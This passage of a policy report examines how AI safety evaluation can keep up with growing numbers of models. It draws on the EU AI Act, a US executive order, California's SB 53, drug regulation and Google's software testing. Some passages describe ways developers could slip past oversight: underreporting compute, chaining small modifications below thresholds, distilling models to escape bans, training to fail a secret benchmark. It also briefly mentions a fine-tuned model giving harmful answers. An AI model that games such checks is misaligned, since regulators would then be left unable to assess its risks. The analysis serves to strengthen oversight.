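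Having more models wouldn't delay releases, because developers don't need the Commission's approval. Under the code, they send their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release. They can take up to 15 business days longer if they send a shorter interim report and the office believes they are acting in good faith. If ten times as many models crossed the threshold, officials would probably fall behind on the reports, and the models would already be in use.

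The AI Office has begun enforcement, relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeping its formal powers for cases where these fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Office sent on 24 August with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents.

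In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Their open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. A developer just below 10²⁵ FLOP has a reason to underestimate its compute, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it has done so.

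### The American order and its secret benchmark

The United States bases its trigger on a model's ability. The White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

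Developers can volunteer a model for this process. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In an earlier draft, the limit was 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

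The shorter period limits how many models the government must test at once, as well as how long it can test each one. If one covered model arrived each month and the government used all 30 days, it would be testing about one model at any moment, compared with three under the 90-day draft. If ten arrived each month, it would be testing about ten, compared with thirty under the draft.

A trigger based on ability can catch a model trained with too little compute to meet the EU's threshold. But the order's trigger covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The order also has no rule for when an updated version must be retested. The framework that agencies finished in August may contain one, but a month later it was still secret.

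Companies that stay out face no penalty. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), notes that they may still lose government contracts or the chance to become trusted partners. It also advises developers to plan for staff with security clearances. A large American company can do that and has good reason to cooperate. A small developer may not be able to, and a Chinese company that publishes its weights has little to gain from taking part.

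Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to fail it, but nobody outside the government can check whether the tasks measure real hacking ability or whether the threshold is in the right place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If too many models were covered, the agency could raise the threshold to reduce its workload without the public knowing.

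The Federation proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the whole access period is only 30 days, but the centres could check the benchmark in advance and leave individual models to the NSA. The government could also publish how many models it had tested and how many qualified without revealing any tasks.

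### The White House accord and California's law

In the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, the six companies promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Because the commitments apply to companies, the number of auditors needn't grow with the number of models. An auditor who examined how a company decides which versions to test could improve the testing of all of them. But an audit of its procedures wouldn't show that any one version was safe, and the accord doesn't cover the small developers that would start building models if training became cheap.

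California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes compute that the developer spends on later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

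The law requires developers to disclose their testing but does not prescribe a particular test. Large developers choose their own criteria for when a modification is substantial and must explain them in a published safety framework. A company could choose criteria that few modifications meet, but it would have to do so publicly. A new company with an efficiently trained near-human model could fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds, either of which would exempt it from the risk summaries.

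### Triggers that companies set themselves

Developers' own safety frameworks contain more specific triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo one. One trigger was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms, and the other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and improvements in elicitation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

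Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.51 years. Both of Anthropic's triggers would therefore have required a comprehensive assessment about twice a year.

Later frameworks rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version provides for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if their capability rises unexpectedly, and existing models if OpenAI changes how it releases them, for example by publishing the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic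 replaced its policy with one built around regular risk reports.

The table compares how these triggers would respond to more versions and more developers.

| Trigger | Ten times as many versions from the same developers | Ten times as many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Every new frontier model | Up to ten times as many assessments | Ten times as many |
| Fourfold increase in effective compute | Little change if overall progress is no faster | Ten times as many |
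| Material increase in capability | Depends on the size of each step and on the company's judgement | Ten times as many |
| Fixed interval, such as six months | No change | Ten times as many |

The last column assumes that the new developers adopt the same frameworks, which is doubtful. A fixed interval makes the workload predictable, but a dangerous version released just after one report could be in use for months before the next. Combining an interval with a capability trigger, as the EU's code does, reduces that risk.

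Triggers based on capability also have a practical problem. A developer has to test an update to know whether its capability has risen. If that first test is too shallow to show an improvement, the developer will skip the fuller test that might have found it.

### How cheap training defeats compute thresholds

A compute threshold works as long as dangerous abilities require very large training runs. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the same ability would take only 10²³ FLOP after two years, which is the level at which the EU begins to regard a model as general-purpose.

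Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, may already be an example. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while GPT-5 is well above it. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the threshold separates two models with about the same general ability. The Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 anyway.

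An invented example shows how this affects the number of tests. Suppose ten models reach a dangerous level of ability in one year. Eight of them took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and four of those took more than 10²⁶. In a later year, 100 models reach the same level.

| Filter | First year, 10 models | 100 models, same mix of training runs | 100 models, the 90 extra ones all below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
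| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| California threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Accurate test of the dangerous ability | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The right-hand column is the worrying case, because cheap training would cause the increase. Regulators might see a stable workload and conclude that testing was keeping up, even though 92 of the 100 dangerous models had never entered the European process.

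The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also covers models that don't need so much attention. As leading companies train larger models, an inefficient model above the threshold may be far behind the best. Its developer can ask for an exemption, but the Commission then has to spend time on the request.

Lowering the compute threshold each year would keep pace with better algorithms, and the Commission has the power to change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, so it would work best with a quick test of ability.

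The EU's legal definition of "systemic risk" depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. But a model that can help with a biological attack doesn't become less dangerous when another company builds a more capable one, so a rising threshold makes sense only if the greatest dangers always come from the most advanced models. By the time many cheap models reach today's level, the legal threshold may have risen above them.

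### Small changes that add up

Successive modifications can also each stay below a trigger even if their total would exceed it. Suppose five developers modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the compute that had gone into the version they started from. Together they multiply the total compute by 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7. If each counts only their own modification and treats the previous version as the original, none crosses the EU's one-third threshold. This would be an expensive way to avoid the rule, and the developers might not intend to avoid it, but the last model could be very different from the first.

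Small gains in capability are a more likely problem. The code lets developers disregard minor gains over a safe reference model, and it doesn't clearly rule out using one "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next. Anthropic's 2025 policy handled this better by comparing each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If three updates each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6, the total increase would be a factor of about 4.1, so the third would trigger a new assessment even though no single update was large.

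Regulators could close most of this gap by requiring developers to add up changes since the last full evaluation. That is easy for a company's own models, but for a chain of public derivatives it requires everyone who modifies a model to record what they changed, and many don't.

### The case for narrow triggers

Supporters of the present rules can reply that the rules are supposed to exempt most models from testing. Running the full automated tests on every new public model would cost about $32 billion a year, and nearly all of that would go to testing models that couldn't do serious harm. The European Commission describes the safety chapter of its code as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A wider rule would take evaluators away from those models, and outside evaluators often have too little time for them already. It would also burden small businesses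 that adapt a model for their own customers.

Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Officials who know that a large run is coming can book specialists and arrange access in advance. A compute threshold that misses some models may still be worth keeping for this early warning, especially since the largest runs are the most likely to produce abilities that nobody has seen before.

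The reply is convincing about full evaluations, but much less so as a reason to ignore every model below the threshold, because a screening test costs so little. At $100 each, screening all 327 models that Epoch AI counted as certainly or possibly above 10²³ FLOP would cost about $33,000. If 5% of them needed the full automated tests, at $35,600 a model, that would add about $570,000. The Commission could use the results to decide which models to designate, instead of waiting for an incident or a warning from its scientific advisers.

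With ten times as many models, the screening would still cost only about $330,000. But if cheap training also raised the share that needed full tests from 5% to 30%, about 980 models would need them, at a cost of about $35 million. A government could afford that, but it would have far more trouble finding experts to examine 980 models.

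## How drug regulation handles large numbers of products

Drug regulators also have far more products than experts to check them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) copes by requiring full trials once for each new drug and a much smaller test for each copy, known as a *generic drug*. It approved 689 generics in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Generics fill nearly nine in ten American prescriptions.

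### Full trials once, small tests for copies

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases. It first looks for a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers, then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients, and finally compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in as many as 3,000. The FDA can accept much less evidence for a drug that treats a rare condition. For example, it approved Voraxaze, which treats toxic levels of a cancer drug, based on data from 22 patients (Woodcock, 2012, *FDA User Fee Agreements*).

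The maker of a generic doesn't repeat these trials. Woodcock (2016), who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in *Prioritizing Public Health* that the company must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and meets the same manufacturing standards. It must also show *bioequivalence*, meaning that the body absorbs both products at the same rate and to the same extent. The company can then rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective.

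In fiscal year 2027, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for a new drug application with clinical data and $375,684 for a generic application, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. But the generic route saves the company more work than it saves the regulator. The FDA's standard review target is ten months for both kinds of application, and a generic takes an average of 1,663 staff hours to review, or four-fifths of one employee's working year. An AI regulator that accepted smaller tests for some models could still need many staff to check them.

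### The bioequivalence test

The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose to measure the drug's highest concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration against time.

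For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The 90% confidence interval for that ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If *r* is the observed ratio, *n* the number of volunteers, *s* the typical variation within one person (on a logarithmic scale) and *t* a standard statistical multiplier that depends on *n*, the interval runs between

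*r* × exp(−*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)) and *r* × exp(+*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)).

Suppose 24 volunteers absorb 95% as much of the generic as of the original, and *s* is 0.198, meaning one person's results vary by about 20% between doses. With *t* = 1.717, the interval runs from 86.1% to 104.8%, so the generic passes. If they absorbed only 88% as much, the interval would run from 79.8% to 97.1% and the generic would fail. A generic that delivered 20% less of the drug than the original would therefore almost certainly fail, although people sometimes think the rule allows it.

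A small study makes the test harder to pass. With six volunteers and the same 95% ratio, the interval would run from 74.5% to 121.2%. A drug company therefore has a reason to run a large enough study. Developers testing for dangerous AI capabilities have the opposite incentive, because less testing is likely to reveal fewer of those capabilities.

The FDA adjusts the method for drugs where a small difference in dose could be life-threatening. Volunteers take each product twice, so that researchers can also compare how much the results vary. Companies must submit every study of the same formulation, including failed ones, and can't drop a result just because it is unusual.

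Much of this could apply to AI. Kaya used this kind of equivalence test to compare compressed models with their parents, and a regulator could also require developers to disclose failed tests. But bioequivalence is convincing because the two products contain the same molecule, so similar levels in the blood should have similar effects. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for models, and experiments have shown that safeguards can weaken while general test scores hold steady.

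Some drugs have the same problem. The diabetes drug liraglutide is a complex synthetic peptide, and the FDA had to fund research into better ways to compare its structure and impurities. It approved the first generic in December 2024, nearly 15 years after the original. The same research helped it approve a generic of a higher-dose version eight months later. Research into measures of similarity between models might also be useful repeatedly, although a model's behaviour is far harder to summarise than a peptide's structure.

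Copying is simpler for software than for drugs. A drug factory can make a bad batch, so the FDA has to inspect factories as well as review applications. Two copies of a model file are identical, and anyone can confirm this by comparing their digital fingerprints.

### Changes to approved drugs

Manufacturers often change a drug's production or labelling after approval. They need the FDA's approval before selling a drug with a major change. For many moderate changes, they notify the agency and can go ahead immediately or after 30 days. Generic makers submitted 2,565 changes between October and December 2025, and only 482 (19%) needed approval first, according to the FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report*.

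AI regulators could sort model updates the same way, which would be clearer than letting each developer decide which changes are material. But the FDA has decades of evidence about which changes affect a drug. Even fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards, so for now regulators could safely put only a few kinds of update, such as 8-bit compression, in the lighter category.

### The generic backlog

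The short route for generics worked so well that applications overwhelmed the FDA. Companies submitted 352 applications in 1990 and 1,103 in 2012, and staffing didn't keep pace (Woodcock, 2016, *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 (GDUFA)*). The 1984 law that created the route set a limit of 180 days, but the number of applications that had waited longer rose from 51 in 2000 to 2,299 in 2012. By then the median time to approval was about 31 months, including the time companies took to answer questions.

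In 2012 Congress passed a law requiring makers of generic drugs to pay about $300 million a year in fees. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its first response to each application, which could be an approval or a list of faults. It also promised to respond by September 2017 to 90% of the backlog, which in October 2012 held 2,866 applications for generics and 1,873 for changes to existing ones.

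The FDA hired 1,192 people in three years, reorganised its generics office and replaced its fragmented computer systems. At companies' request, it began raising problems as reviewers found them instead of saving them all for one letter. It also gave priority to the first generic version of each drug. It met its target for the backlog by July 2016, 15 months early.

The agency did this even though it received 1,473 applications in the 2014 fiscal year, nearly twice the 750 a year it had planned for. Applications also needed about four rounds of review on average before approval, and only 27 were approved in the first round between 2009 and July 2014. AI evaluators who plan only for the number of new models could also underestimate their workload, since a developer whose model fails a test will probably fix it and submit it again.

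Whether patients got generics sooner is less clear. *Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA* gave the industry's figures, in which the median time to approval rose from 31 months in 2012 to an estimated 42 in 2014. But the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's review time fell from 28 months for applications submitted in 2012 to about 14 for those submitted in 2015. Both can be true, because approving old applications raised the median for the year in which they were approved. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs, but Competition Still Lags* (2019) found that the FDA approved 16.9% more generics in the law's first five years than in the previous five, but that the median approval time didn't fall significantly.

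The table compares figures from 2012 with the latest ones. The number waiting in 2026 comes from Lachman Consultants' *OGD's Official March 2026 Statistical Report Just Issued* (2026), and the approval time comes from Pharma Now's *FDA Generic Drug Review Times Drop as First-Cycle Approvals Climb* (2026). Both relay FDA data.

| | 2012 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Generic applications waiting for the FDA | 2,866 | 1,277 (March 2026) |
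| Median time to approval | About 31 months | 20.3 months (January to March 2026) |
| Time allowed for a standard review | 180 days, often missed | 10 months, for 90% of applications |
| Yearly fees from generic makers | None | $621 million (fiscal 2025) |

In March 2026, another 1,833 applications were waiting for companies to act. Repeated reviews are still common. Only 28 of the 158 approvals between October and December 2025 came in the first round.

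The FDA's recovery shows that money, staff and deadlines can greatly cut a testing backlog, but it took four years. If many developers could build near-human models within months of the first, evaluators would need to have most of the extra capacity in place beforehand. They would also need far more money. The FDA's generics programme cost $734 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while the US centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year.

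Generic drug makers agreed to pay fees because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so a faster review is worth a lot to them. AI developers have much less reason to pay for more evaluators where testing is voluntary. Even the FDA's authority to collect these fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it, according to the FDA's *GDUFA IV*.

The FDA also saves work by relying on factory inspections by regulators in the European Union, Switzerland and Britain. AI institutes could share results in the same way, but they would have to trust each other's methods and agree on who may see a model before release.

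### Drugs altered to escape the law

While generic makers try to show that their product is the same as the original, some underground chemists slightly alter an illegal drug so that it has similar effects but no longer matches anything on the list of banned substances. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which calls these altered drugs *new psychoactive substances*, had recorded more than 1,200 of them by the end of 2023, several times the number of drugs listed in the international treaties.

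Banning drugs one at a time is slow. In March 2011 the US banned five synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. Manufacturers switched to others, including XLR-11, which the US didn't ban until May 2013.

An *analogue law* covers drugs that resemble those on the list. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 applies to a substance intended for human consumption if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly controlled drug and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar effect. Some sellers responded by labelling their products "not for human consumption". Chemists also disagree about what counts as similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge found the definition too vague to apply to the drug in the case, partly because the experts couldn't agree. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors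 to prove that the seller knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue.

A *class-wide ban* outlaws a whole family of drugs, including ones nobody has made yet. Since 2018 the US has banned all substances made by changing fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in any of five specified ways. A chemist can check a molecule against this definition, which makes the law more certain. But the ban also covers substances that might be harmless or useful as antidotes, and scientists complained that the licensing rules slowed their work. When Congress made the ban permanent in 2025, it relaxed some of the rules for research. Drug makers can also switch to a family the ban doesn't cover. Nitazenes, which are strong opioids with a different structure, became more common after China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019.

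Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, which bans the supply of almost anything that alters a person's mental state, apart from exempt products such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A government review in 2018 found that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops, but some of the trade had moved to street dealers. Lawyers argued in court over whether the Act covered nitrous oxide, which has medical uses.

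A list of banned AI models would fail faster than a list of banned drugs, because changing a single weight produces a different file. A rule against "substantially similar" models would probably cause the same arguments as the Analogue Act. A class-wide ban could cover every derivative of a particular base model, and ancestry tests could identify many of them. But a developer could avoid the ban by distilling the model into new weights, much as drug makers avoided the fentanyl ban by switching to nitazenes.

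A ban based on what a model can do would close that gap, but no one would know whether a model was illegal until someone tested it. Either kind of ban would need an exemption for research, since safety researchers often make harmful models to study them. Enforcement would also be harder than with drugs, because a drug maker has to produce and transport every dose, which gives police repeated chances to intercept it, while a single uploaded model can supply everyone who wants a copy.

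### Monitoring after approval

Trials before approval are too small to find rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no such case. If a million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 100 of them. Trials also often leave out patients with other illnesses and end before slow harms appear.

A well-known example is the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Such discoveries are common. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning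 or a public safety notice. Half of those 71 had their first such problem more than four years after approval.

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the FDA. The reports can reveal an unexpected problem, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The FDA therefore built Sentinel, a system that searches health records and insurance claims to compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't. The agency can also approve a promising drug early on the condition that the company runs further trials, or restrict a risky one to trained prescribers and closely monitored patients.

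AI companies could monitor models on their own servers much faster than this. A popular model handles so many requests that automated checks could find even a rare safeguard failure within hours, and the company could then change the model for all users at once.

But nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way, and a person who misuses one has a strong reason to hide it. Monitoring also works only if the early cases do little enough harm to tolerate. Most side effects harm one patient at a time, so a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases and protect later patients. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first case could be a catastrophe. Monitoring is therefore a good way to find frequent, limited harms, such as bad medical advice, but it can't replace testing for the worst ones.

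### Should AI have its own FDA?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by risk and approve the most dangerous before their release. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's example to recommend approval at several stages of a model's development, followed by monitoring. Such a system is attractive mainly because the developer has to show that its product is safe. An official who lacks evidence can refuse approval, whereas the evaluators of today's models often have to accept whatever access and time a company offers.

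In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell raise several difficulties with applying drug-style approval to AI. A model is hard to define as a product because it changes with its fine-tuning, tools and settings, whereas a drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of the most serious AI harms as well as a drug trial estimates the risk of a side effect. Responsibility is also spread among the companies that train, modify and deploy a model. Carpenter and Ezell argue against simply copying the FDA, but they think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable.

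Another critic, Jeremy Howard, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power over AI in the hands of governments and a few large companies. Drug regulation suggests that the cost of approval can favour large companies, but the generic route shows that a regulator can also make it much cheaper for competitors to enter a market. AI has no such route yet because there is no accepted way to show that two models are equivalent.

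Approval also takes time, and officials may be too cautious because the public notices a harmful product they approved more than a useful one they delayed. Before 1992, American patients often got new drugs later than patients elsewhere. Woodcock told the Senate that fees from drug companies then helped to cut the average approval time from two years to 1.1 years, and that by 2011 the FDA was approving most innovative drugs before any other regulator. Slow approval is therefore partly due to a lack of money. But even the FDA's ten-month target would be too long for most AI models, because developers elsewhere might publish several equally capable models while a regulator was still reviewing one.

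The case for requiring approval is strongest for the few base models near a danger threshold, because a regulator could examine each one closely before its developer published the weights. The case is much weaker for the many models derived from them.

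## How software engineering tests large numbers of versions

The FDA can take ten months to review a drug, but Google's programmers change the company's code tens of thousands of times a day and need to find most faults within hours. Large software companies cope by automating nearly all of their testing and finding ways to skip tests that are unlikely to fail.

### Continuous integration

In *continuous integration*, programmers merge their changes into a shared codebase many times a day, and a program tests the result automatically. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) described a system that ran 150 million tests on an average day for more than 13,000 projects. Google had 4.2 million separate tests, almost all automated, according to Micco's *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch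 Testing* (2023) reports that Google's Chrome browser averages 8.9 million test runs a day.

Google at first tried to test every change separately. The number of test runs was roughly the number of changes times the number of tests per change. Both were growing steadily, so the total grew quadratically. When both doubled, the number of runs quadrupled. AI evaluators could face the same problem, because cheaper training would bring more models and each newly discovered danger would add tests.

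Google now tests changes in batches. When Memon and colleagues studied the system, it took a snapshot of the code about every 45 minutes at busy times, then ran each affected test once, however many changes had affected it. If a test fails, another program searches the changes made since the test last passed for the one responsible. A simple search can halve the list with each run, so it needs about ten runs to find one faulty change among 1,000. Batching can delay results, and Memon and colleagues saw some programmers wait up to nine hours for theirs.

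Even though the telecoms company Ericsson spends millions on test equipment, it still has to test in batches. Its managers weigh buying more machines against waiting longer for results or dropping tests and missing some faults.

Batching works because each change builds on the ones before it and the company releases only the combined result. Models from different developers don't combine, so 20 new models still need 20 evaluations. But a developer can batch its own updates. It could save copies during training and test only the latest. If that copy fails a test, the developer could test the earlier ones to find when the problem began.

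Running the same automated tests on every version is the part of continuous integration that transfers best to AI. At one cent a question, a developer could put 1,000 short questions to each internal version for $10. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests cost about $4,400 even without repeats, so the developer might run those once a week. Google similarly runs limited tests before it accepts a change and more complete ones afterwards.

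Passing a retest is weaker evidence of a fix in a model than in ordinary software, though. When a code change makes a failing test pass, the fault is usually gone. A model trained on the questions it got wrong may learn only the answers to those questions, so the developer needs a supply of new ones. Software testing methods also don't make expert probing any faster.

### Regression test selection

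A *regression* is a fault in something that used to work. *Regression test selection* means rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. At Google, programmers list the other code that each piece of code uses. A program builds a map from these lists and finds every test that depends on the changed code, directly or indirectly. Suppose an app's login page uses an encryption library and its photo editor doesn't. When the library changes, the program reruns the login tests and skips the photo tests. A more precise map would record which lines of code each test runs, but Google's code changes too quickly to keep such records up to date.

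Even with a map, there can be too many tests to run. Memon and colleagues saw sets of up to 1.6 million affected tests. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports that at another company, selecting tests by code coverage still leaves 40–50% of them to run on one key project.

Few of these tests find anything. Of the 5.6 million tests that Memon and colleagues followed for a month in 2016, 91% passed at least once and never failed. Only 1.23% detected a new fault or the repair of an old one, and nearly all of those were close to the changed code on the map. In a simulation, running only the tests within ten links of a change used 42% less computing, and running only those within six links used 55% less. Neither set of tests missed a fault, although Memon and colleagues warn that the exact distances may not hold at other companies.

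*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning system that Google has since added to rank tests by how likely they are to start failing. The ranking is based on each test's past failures, the size of the recent changes and how far those changes are from the test on the map. Google runs the top-ranked tests about every 20 minutes. In an evaluation on three months of data, running the top 25% of tests caught 85% of faulty changes and cut the median time to detect a fault from 107 minutes to 37.

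A random 25% of tests caught 56% of faulty changes, because one faulty change often breaks several tests. If a change breaks *m* tests, the probability that a random quarter of all tests includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.75ᵐ, which is 58% when *m* is 3.

AI evaluators can't use a similar map to rule out tests, because nearly every weight in most neural networks contributes to every answer, so a change to the weights could affect any test. The nearest equivalent to the distance between a change and a test is how closely the test's subject resembles the new training data. But an evaluator who reran only programming tests on the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code would have missed its harmful answers on other subjects.

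Prediction is more promising because it needs only a record of past changes and their results. Google's system could learn from about 20,000 faulty changes, whereas the broadest study of emergent misalignment covered 104 fine-tuned copies. A large AI developer could collect many more examples from its own internal versions. But past results are a poor guide to new problems. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that past failure rates can't identify tests that fail for the first time, and a new dangerous ability would show up in those tests. Google can also accept missing 15% of faulty changes at first because it runs the remaining tests soon afterwards. A developer should therefore use predictions to decide which tests to run first, and still finish the others before release.

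Test selection does work for the ordinary software around a model. If a developer replaces only the filter that blocks harmful answers, the results of ability tests run without the filter still hold, and only the safeguard tests need repeating.

### Results that vary between runs

Engineers call a software test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same code, perhaps because a server was slow to respond. According to 2017 slides from Google, 1.5% of all test runs gave flaky results. When a test begins to fail, Google runs it ten more times, and a single pass shows that it is flaky. This saves a lot of effort, since about 40% of the tests that both passed and failed in Memon and colleagues' data were merely flaky.

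The same rule would be dangerous for AI. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might help with an attack in one attempt out of ten. If an evaluator saw one harmful answer and repeated the request ten times, the chance of ten more harmful answers would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Under Google's rule, the evaluator would almost always dismiss the problem as a flaky test. In software, an occasional failure often means that the test is faulty, but in a model it may be the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Evaluators should therefore estimate how often the model fails instead of discarding failures that don't recur.

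Software tests also usually need a known correct result, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Our Research Program*. Some AI tests have one, such as a hacking exercise in which the model must find hidden text. But most requests have many acceptable answers, and nobody has written a complete specification of how a model should behave. Testers can partly get round this by comparing answers that should agree. For example, a model that refuses a request in English for instructions to make a weapon should also refuse the same request in French. This comparison reveals inconsistent safeguards, but a model that gives the instructions in both languages would pass.

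### Combinatorial testing

Some faults appear only when certain settings are combined. A program with ten on-off settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations, which may be too many to test. *Combinatorial testing* uses a small set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or for any three or more. Six configurations are enough to cover every pair in this program. The table shows one such set, with the settings labelled A to J.

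| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Every setting is off in test 1 and on in three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so each setting can have a different three. Any two settings are both off in test 1. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping. Because their groups of three differ, each setting is also on in some test where the other is off. The six tests therefore include all four combinations of every pair.

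*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) reports that *n* tests can cover every pair among as many as C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) binary settings, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a* and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six tests can therefore cover every pair among 10 settings, and eight can do so for 35 settings, which have more than 34 billion configurations. Covering every group of three among 10 settings takes 12 tests, and covering every group of four takes 24.

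The amount of testing needed depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a real fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings could have found 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, estimated that testing every combination of three settings would find roughly 90% of the faults in each of the four systems they compared. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that all or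 nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. However, these figures include only faults that somebody had noticed, and a fault that needs eight conditions might go unnoticed for years.

The 2009 article also describes a trial in which two small teams tested the same program in each of ten commercial projects. The teams that covered every pair of settings found 2.4 times as many faults per hour as those that chose tests by hand, and 13% more faults in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the trial, founded a company that sells combinatorial testing tools.

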